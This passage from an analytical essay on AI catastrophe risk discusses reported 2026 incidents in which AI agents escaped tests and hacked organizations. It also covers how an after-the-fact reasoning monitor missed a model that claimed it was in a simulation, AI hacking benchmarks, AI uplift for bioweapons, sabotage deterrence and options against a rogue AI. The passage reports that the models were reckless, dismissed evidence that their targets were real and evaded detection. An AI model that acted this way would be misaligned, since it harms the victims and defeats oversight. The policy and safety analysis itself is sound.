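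The earliest of these cases dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. One of the three victims was a security company. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that none of the three had detected the intrusion, although Anthropic had reached only two of them when it published its account.

One automatic defense did work in that company's case. A model had published harmful software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had installed it.

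In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had skipped. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its first explanation, which had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and were reckless in pursuing their task. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each model worked alone, and none tried to conceal what it had done.

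Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably catch such behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A defender that relies on one AI to monitor another therefore needs some evidence not written by the monitored AI.

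Hugging Face's success in noticing its intruder looks less typical beside these cases. It is one of three victims for which it is clear whether they noticed, and the other two did not. Hugging Face is a technology company that already used AI to read its security records, and the attack on it was much noisier. The sample is tiny, and it leaves out any break-ins that neither side has found.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

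By December, AI models had become better at attacking networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which two newer OpenAI models took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building the network with a security firm. It had followed many of the usual recommendations for defense and had not deliberately left a way in.

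| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the July attack, failed every time.

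The institute's test measured what an attacker can do when nobody responds. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that the model ran without its safeguards, and that an error in the setup gave it a head start. Hugging Face's defenses did not keep the July intruder out either, but somebody noticed and acted, which limited the damage.

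A watchful defender has a better chance against an attacker that takes many actions. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm that someone acts on. An attack with 17,000 actions, about as many events as Hugging Face recorded, then has an 82 percent chance of causing at least one such alarm. With 1,700 actions, the chance is 16 percent. The hundreds of agents that made the July attack so worrying probably also made it easier to detect. A more skilled model that needs fewer attempts would be harder to detect.

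Speed also matters. If a company's security staff leave at 6 p.m. on Friday and return at 9 a.m. on Monday, an attacker has 63 hours, about four times what GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. The two days that Hugging Face reportedly took would also have been too long in most runs. A real network may be harder to take than Zero Energy, and an attacker who has to avoid alarms will move more slowly. But a defense that waits for a person to read an alert is becoming too slow, and letting software disconnect machines without asking gives it the kind of authority that cautious owners hesitate to grant.

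### What the intrusion supports

The weakest-link view is right about how an unrestricted deployment can come about. Nobody at OpenAI was malicious, the company limited its public products, and its staff received several warnings. The agents still got out, and other developers' restraint made no difference. If such a lapse can happen at one of the best-funded developers, it seems hopeless to count on all twenty to avoid it.

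The intrusion gives much less support to the claim that one unrestricted deployment is enough for catastrophe. The agents caused no deaths and no lasting loss of control, and Hugging Face could undo most of what they did by replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. But the agents were not trying to cause a catastrophe and probably could not have, so the case does not refute the claim for a more capable system with a more harmful goal.

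The best evidence for the containment view is that one victim's disclosure led to the discovery of other break-ins. Hugging Face published what it knew on July 16, which helped OpenAI recognize its own agents four days later. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to find break-ins that nobody had suspected. If each victim has only a one in three chance of noticing an intruder, and those chances are independent, an attacker that breaks into ten organizations has a 98 percent chance of being noticed by at least one. An AI that needs to control much of the world's infrastructure has to break into far more than ten, so someone would probably notice even if most organizations had poor defenses.

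That advantage depends on the first alarm coming early enough for the others to use it. In July, four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's shutdown of the agents, which were still taking over parts of OpenAI's own network during that time. The shutdown was also possible only because the agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. If the same agents had been running on an open-weight model in a stranger's data center, Hugging Face could still have removed them from its systems, but it would have had nobody to contact who could shut them down.

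## A pathogen made with the help of one unrestricted model

Once a contagious disease starts spreading from person to person, it needs no further effort from whoever released it, and nobody can switch it off. Protecting people against a new virus also takes longer than patching software, since a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to reach everyone. Some people who doubt that one AI could take over the world therefore still worry that one could help somebody start a pandemic. In the terms of the single domain theorem, biology is the domain most likely to be sufficient for catastrophe.

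Having the better AI may not help defenders much against a pathogen. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that many viruses still have no cure, and that a pathogen multiplies while researchers work on a treatment. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* similarly says that even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a somewhat weaker model.

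### Where the claim that attackers are ahead comes from

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which draws on advice from more than 100 experts, says that attackers may currently have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it. The report relies on one study for this, RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio et al., 2025), which Stephen Turner summarizes in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025).

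The study is qualitative. Aveggio and her co-authors describe five broad differences between attackers and defenders and judge which side each one favors. Four favor attackers:

- Pathogens spread faster than people can develop, test and distribute vaccines.
- An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defenses cost billions and need paying for indefinitely.
- An attacker can pick one pathogen, but defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and for any that somebody engineers.
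- An attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure of defense could be a disaster.

Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, though this advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

The four-to-one count doesn't show how large each advantage is, and one large advantage could outweigh several small ones. The study also isn't specifically about AI. Two of the attackers' advantages look weaker than the study suggests. Clean air and good masks work against almost anything that spreads through the air, so defenders don't need a separate defense for every pathogen, and spending on them also protects people against ordinary flu. Failure harms attackers too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample funds and trained scientists, and spent several years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, it killed nobody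 with them. It turned to nerve gas, and the police broke it up after its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

Biotechnology has become much cheaper, with the cost of reading a human genome falling about a million-fold, but there has been no noticeable change in how often people attack with pathogens or how much harm these attacks do. However, such attacks are so rare that even a tripling of the risk might not show up in the record for decades.

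### The steps before anyone falls ill

Between advice from a chatbot and an outbreak there are several steps, and people other than the AI developer can interrupt each of them.

| Step | Who else can interrupt it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Journals, and the owners of biological databases and specialized AI tools |
| Materials | Companies that sell DNA and laboratory supplies |
| Skill | Universities and employers that train and vet staff |
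| Production | Contract laboratories, safety inspectors, police and intelligence services |
| Release | Police beforehand, then health agencies, hospitals and the owners of buildings |

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures that RAND researchers proposed in August, covering information, materials, detection and deterrence. The AI developer's own safeguards are only part of the information measures.

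Before a pathogen is released, safety roughly follows Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, because an attacker has to get past every barrier and a single impassable one is enough to stop them. Suppose 100 people try to start a pandemic. Each has a 10 percent chance of acquiring the knowledge and a 30 percent chance of completing each of the other four steps, one of which is obtaining materials. The chance that at least one person succeeds is 8 percent. If an unrestricted model raises the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 90 percent, the total rises to 52 percent. If companies that sell DNA then reduce the chance of obtaining materials from 30 to 3 percent, the total falls to 7 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the nineteen restrained developers could make up for the twentieth without changing its model.

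Restraint by chatbot makers doesn't cover even the whole first step, because biologists also use specialized AI tools trained on biological data. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 of these tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. In another study, 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Axios reports a proposal to narrow this gap by letting only legitimate scientists use the data that is easiest to misuse. Most biological data is public because it helps people cure diseases, so any such limit would also hinder that work.

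### Beginners in the laboratory

The largest trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work found little effect. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus, using a harmless one. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, which is roughly what an unrestricted deployment would offer.

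Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 percent compared with 55 percent), and they got further on nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

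The trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of people without AI and 40 percent of those with it to finish, but so few finished in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the tasks.

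AI helps far more with problems solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems of this kind. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The comparison with experts favors the beginners, who could take much longer than the 15 to 30 minutes per question that experts had, and the study had only 57 participants. Even so, the AI models often did better alone than with a beginner's help, which suggests that people were not yet getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little trouble with the models' safeguards.

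### Whether skilled hands are still the bottleneck

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the records of the laboratory trial and found that many participants failed at one task because they had not tried a plan that could have worked. The two results above fit a common view among biologists that AI can explain an experiment but cannot supply the practical skill people acquire only by doing it, but a lack of that skill explains fewer of the failures in this task than the original analysis suggested. Participants first had to choose a plan, which they could do entirely at the computer, and then carry it out by hand. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21 percent) succeeded. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had tried a workable plan, which raises the success rate among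 those who did to 41 percent. Many of the others had followed bad advice from their AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. That seems likely. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, even though they had only one task to do and someone else had set up the laboratory for them.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard, since the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded that existing models could guide a motivated user. But MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider current precautions sufficient, and RAND's lead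 author told Axios that AI has not yet crossed the most dangerous thresholds. Bengio and colleagues describe a further disagreement about whether AI mainly helps beginners or trained people. If it mainly helps trained people, a trial with beginners tests the wrong group.

Someone without laboratory skills might also outsource the work. Contract laboratories run experiments for customers, and AI agents can now operate some laboratory equipment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test, run only in simulation, of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself on three harmless organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw data from routine experiments. GPT-6 Astra did better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, but still had weaknesses. Outsourcing removes the need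 for laboratory skills, but a contract laboratory can ask what an experiment is for and refuse to do it, though how much protection that gives depends on whether the laboratory asks.

### What a downloaded model can do

The models in the laboratory trial date from mid-2025. Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so anyone can now download a model with more general ability than those had. Such a model may still be worse at biology, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this protected a model against harmful retraining ten times as well as safeguards added after training.

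Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data is one of the few restraints that still work after the model is published, because users can switch off its refusals but have to teach it what it never learned. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained them as an attacker might and reported that they still fell short of the level it classes as high risk. That result is weak evidence about the much stronger open models of late 2026, whose developers may not have been as careful. A single good open model trained without this filtering would also undo much of the benefit.

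### Defenses that do not depend on the developer

*Screening DNA orders.* Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Most large suppliers do this, but in most countries no law requires it. So, as with the twenty developers, an attacker whom nineteen suppliers turn away can try the twentieth. AI has helped improve screening. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. The team warned the programs' makers, and most of them updated their programs before the team published. The updated programs still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work.

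Many countries began testing sewage for known viruses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Detecting an unknown virus early requires sequencing all the genetic material in samples and looking for any sequence that is becoming more common. *Bioweapons*, an unsigned research report, credits the Nucleic Acid Observatory with pioneering this method. AI can find suspicious sequences in huge datasets, but people still have to collect the samples, and few places collect them to look for unknown pathogens.

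A good respirator works from the first day of an outbreak, even if nobody has identified the pathogen. RAND has studied how Americans could protect themselves with such equipment in three catastrophic pandemic scenarios where no vaccine is ready. AI contributes very little to this defense because factories and stockpiles limit the supply of equipment. In March 2020, the US stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks that health officials thought the country would need in a year of severe pandemic.

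Filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable airborne pathogens before anyone breathes them in. According to *Bioweapons*, one type of lamp can disable over 95 percent of them in rooms with people in them. Few buildings have such lamps, so the obstacle is installation, as it was for software patches on old equipment.

Researchers designed COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome. The first approval of a vaccine that had completed a large trial came in Britain, 326 days after the genome was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour would save only a few days, since trials and manufacturing took most of the rest. AI may help more before an outbreak, by finding drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

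AI developers want to help with defense. *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* mentions OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, which aims to speed up defensive technology. It also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who writes that attack and defense in biology are asymmetric but that future technology might shift the balance toward defense. At present, developers' models speed up screening and research, while masks and air filters mainly need buyers. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most of these measures would work against AI-enabled threats.

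A head start therefore helps some defenses more than others. Six months is long enough to update every screening program in the world, but far too short to refit the world's schools and offices.

### An outbreak against the clock

In January 2020 researchers at the University of Hong Kong estimated that COVID-19 infections in Wuhan were doubling every 6.4 days and that each patient infected about 2.7 others. If *N* people have caught a disease when officials notice it, and infections double every *d* days, the total after *t* days is

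*N* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

At the Wuhan rate, a single infection grows to 1,000 in about 64 days. The table shows the number of infections 100 days after officials notice the outbreak, which is when a vaccine would be ready if the 100-day goal were met.

| Infections when officials notice | Doubling every 6.4 days | Doubling every 12.8 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 51 million | 225,000 |
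| 10,000 | 505 million | 2.2 million |

Even a vaccine in 100 days comes too late to prevent a disaster if nothing else slows the disease. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, and an outbreak growing at the Wuhan rate would have run out of people to infect long before then. Vaccinating people after approval takes more time. A year after Britain approved the vaccine, just over half of the world's people had received a dose.

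Noticing the outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 10,000 gives 21 more days to respond. Slowing the spread helps much more. If infections take twice as long to double, there are 225 times fewer after 100 days. Preventing 39 percent of infections would slow the spread this much if patients take as long to infect others as before, and preventing 63 percent would stop the growth. Masks and cleaner air together could plausibly prevent that many if enough people had them from the start. This supports Buterin's preference for defenses that are already in place when an attack comes.

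The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because people avoid each other when they see others dying, even if nobody tells them to. But it may be too optimistic about how fast a disease can spread. Some early estimates put COVID-19's doubling time at around three days, and at that rate one infection could in principle reach everyone within 100 days. An attacker might also choose a disease that people pass on before they feel ill, which would delay its detection.

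### Mass death and human extinction

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of humanity but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover. Its examples of catastrophe include two natural pandemics: the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the people alive today would cause more than 800 million deaths and would count as a catastrophe by any definition used here.

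Killing everyone is much harder. A disease that killed 99.9 percent of humanity would leave about 8 million people, including many on remote islands and others who happened to be resistant. As deaths mounted, survivors would have fewer contacts and more reason to hide, so the disease would be less likely to reach them. Europe's population took generations to recover from the Black Death. Recovery from a 99.9 percent loss is far less certain, because the survivors might be unable to keep power stations, farms and medicine going.

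A person with a grudge and one unrestricted model might therefore cause mass death, if the model is good enough and every barrier fails, but would be very unlikely to cause extinction with a single pathogen. Even Sable, the superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, does not rely on its pandemic alone. But there may be more than one attacker, as with Bostrom's easy nukes. An open-weight model that could help the first attacker could also help the next, and the second outbreak might begin while hospitals were still full from the first.

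## Plans for states to stop an unrestricted system

A model that could help one attacker start a pandemic could also help others, so governments have a reason to stop the model itself as well as the attacks. They can threaten, sabotage or regulate a dangerous system's developer before the system runs, or try to remove the system after it has spread.

### Threatening sabotage before the system runs

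The best-known plan for acting early comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI. They expect great powers to try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because a rival that controlled the system could gain a decisive advantage, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. Each state would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and this threat would deter all of them from starting one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

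The idea of using force against a rogue project predates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes, Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that the parties to an international moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wanted a treaty first, but MAIM could begin without one because states already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks.

| Step | What a state does | What it has to be able to see |
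|---|---|---|
| Observe | Spies on rival projects and tracks their chips, data centers and scientists | Whether a project is ordinary work or a bid for dominance |
| Warn | Tells rivals which kinds of AI work it will not accept | Whether the rival has stopped |
| Sabotage | Secretly spoils training runs, then attacks openly through computer networks | Where the important machines and backup copies are |
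| Escalate | Strikes data centers, then threatens targets unrelated to AI | How the rival will interpret the strike |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that current AI projects are easy to find and damage. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want developers to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

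The main example of unacceptable work in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. It could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. People would also be most likely to lose control during one, because they would barely be supervising the work.

### Recognizing a bid for dominance

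In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could recognize a bid for superintelligence in time. Counting chips and data centers misses improvements in method. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior US officials. Arnold also worries about false alarms, because a country buying chips for a national cloud service may look like one racing to superintelligence.

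False alarms are a serious problem because real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 200 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid. If they recognize a real bid 90 percent of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 5 percent of the time, they can expect about 11 alarms, about 10 of them false. A state that attacked at every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects.

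Inspections could distinguish an unrestricted system from restricted ones, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted visits to data centers and chips that report their location. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept these measures. MIRI finds this reasoning circular, because a state has to threaten sabotage to get inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could make a different threat, such as one against targets unrelated to AI, but MIRI calls that a form of blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

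A rival can also approach the forbidden work gradually. If AI does 60 percent of a laboratory's research this year and 70 percent next year, no single month's change justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a warning doesn't need to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. However, a research program that becomes slightly more automated each month produces no event as obvious as a power grid failure.

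States may also have little time to act. MIRI cites people who think a recursion could finish before anyone responds, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Even months might not be enough, since in the summer of 2026 OpenAI needed 23 days after a monitoring alert to work out what its own agents were doing, despite having full access to its own records.

### Delay, blame and escalation

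Sabotage may only slow a project down. In an essay, MIRI points out that a developer whose training run goes wrong can restart from the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, but the essay reports no game in which this halted AI development.

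A project that needs 12 months of work but loses one month in every three to sabotage would take 18 months. That delay would hardly deter a government that expects to dominate the world, but it would give everyone else six more months to install patches and improve screening. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise argue that sabotage is useful even against a rival that will not give up, because the rival has to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate shows what it intends.

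Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI makes this much harder, since an advanced system could imitate another country's programming style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start a project, whoever the saboteur is. This answers the objection about deterrence, but a government that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they needed to know who or what was responsible before they could settle on an international response.

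The victim might also retaliate with far greater force. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if laboratories become very good at stopping hackers and spies, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that even missiles would be enough, because he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, in what he and two RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

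Hendrycks and Khoja think such critics are really objecting to the race. They argue that a frightened state might attack a rival's project even without a doctrine, and that agreed warnings at least give the rival a chance to back down. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as normal self-defense also makes it easier to attack a harmless project by mistake.

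Governments might do nothing, even about a real attempt to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have fought preventive wars over a rival's expected gains in power, but predicts that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen some evidence of it. Such disbelief would make war less likely, but it would also make a reckless project more likely to continue.

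Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in AI and makes its own society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so that no single moment offers total dominance. His plan includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that it survives an attack. But this would also make it harder for outsiders to notice if a developer lost control of a system, and harder for the developer to shut it down.

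MAIM works best against a large project run by a rival state. If the twentieth developer is a domestic company, its government can send inspectors instead. If it is a small group running a downloaded model, foreign intelligence agencies are unlikely to be watching it, and none of the three steps after observation can begin until someone finds the group.

### Fighting a system that has already spread

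In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examines what a government could do if prevention failed. He imagines an AI that has copied itself around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only methods that might work worldwide and that the United States could use alone and at short notice. This excludes cutting power to particular data centers, the obvious first response to a smaller outbreak, so his pessimistic conclusions apply to the worst case.

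The most destructive method is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that causes voltage surges in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Vermeer calculates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings.

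The pulses would do enormous damage to power grids and communications, which people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that this option is probably not viable, and that authorities who know where the AI is running would do better to cut off its electricity.

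Another method is to shut down the internet so that the AI cannot spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt this:

- *Routing.* The companies that run the internet's main networks could all stop announcing which addresses they can reach, and most traffic would fail. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
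- *Names.* Twelve organizations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this may be the easiest to arrange. But stored copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI can use the numerical addresses directly.
- *Cables.* Workers could disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would keep working.

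All three would also disrupt banks, hospitals, power companies and emergency services. The changes to names would do more harm to people, who rely on them, than to a clever AI. A shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running, and people would have to coordinate the removal of those copies without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. What he calls digital vermin would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a hunter/killer AI would find and delete it. Welchia, a 2003 worm that deleted a rival worm and overloaded networks in the process, was a crude example of the second kind. If they worked, these programs would do less damage than nuclear explosions or an internet shutdown, but people might lose control of them too. A hunter/killer AI may be too weak if it has strict limits,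 but without them it is itself an unrestricted deployment. It would have a large advantage over the rogue AI because its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

Deleting most of the copies would not be enough. If the rogue AI has 10,000 copies and a hunter deletes 99 percent of them, survivors that double in number every day would be back to 10,000 in less than a week. If a partial internet shutdown slowed the doubling to once a week, recovery would take about 46 days, so the two methods could complement each other. But the hunter needs the network to reach infected machines, so it has to act before the shutdown or reach them some other way. Vermeer suggests using the hunters first, then the shutdown, and nuclear pulses only as a last resort.

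Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other two methods, but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that governments can't rely on any of the three and would do better to arrange joint action in advance and, above all, to prevent such a crisis. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly advises developers to prepare fast and flexible containment measures and to coordinate with governments across borders. Those measures are useful for an incident like the one in July 2026, when the agents were still running on their developer's computers, but Vermeer's scenario begins too late for them to work.

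### Orders that governments can give to companies

By December 2026 governments had begun to use or acquire less dramatic powers.

| Power | Who has to obey | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | One American developer | Other developers with similar models |
| EU power to restrict models, since August 2026 | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Private users of models they have already downloaded |
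| US chip rule, November 2026 | Suppliers and overseas data centers that need American export licenses | Anyone using smuggled chips or chips outside the rule |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July 2026 | Developers of the most powerful systems, within reach of US law | Foreign, hidden or stolen systems |

The directive of June 2026 imposed a license requirement that covered even foreign nationals living in the United States, and it led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. According to Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to a way around the models' safeguards, which was essentially to ask a model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without that workaround. The government lifted the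 order on June 30, after its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had to accept conditions, including reporting malicious activity.

The directive shows that a government can cut off worldwide access to a model within days. It also shows that the easiest developers to stop are those like Anthropic, which had an address, lawyers and control over its own servers, and already limited how people used its models. The order did not affect the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released the same month.

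Orders about a single model can also miss what people build around it. Riegler and colleagues gave a very small model a set of hand-made tools for finding software flaws, and together they found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the tools, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. A regulator who looks only at the model may therefore misjudge what a user can do with it. The result does not show that small models rival the best ones, because the target was artificial and the success came mostly from the tools.

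The European Commission's powers are broader than the American directive. Riegler and colleagues explain that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and, if necessary, restrict their availability. These powers also cover foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. A company that values European customers has a strong reason to comply, but restricting sales does not delete existing copies. The EU's AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers may disagree about whether it covers a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

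The US chip rule acts earlier, by restricting access to the chips that developers need. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies have needed licenses since November 19, 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using overseas data centers to access American chips without importing them. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model, so the rule could give defenders more time before the next one, but it cannot withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already public.

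The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the US Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown, but only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) says developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

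Such an order would work only after somebody recognized the emergency. In July, officials would not have known which company to call until four days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. The bill's definition of an emergency may also be too narrow. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the definition covers a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. A developer's deliberate use of an aligned system to cause a catastrophe would seem to fall outside it, although other laws would apply.

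All four powers work only if officials can find the company responsible and it has something to lose. Most leading AI developers meet both conditions, so these powers could prevent many careless deployments. But officials can't send an order to an escaped copy of a model. A government can order cloud companies to disconnect it, but only after somebody has found the machines it is using.

### What computing power gives away

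Advanced AI still needs a lot of hardware, which is one of the few parts of a secret project that outsiders can see. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. The project would draw 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes. The chip maker, the power company and anyone with satellite pictures could all notice it.

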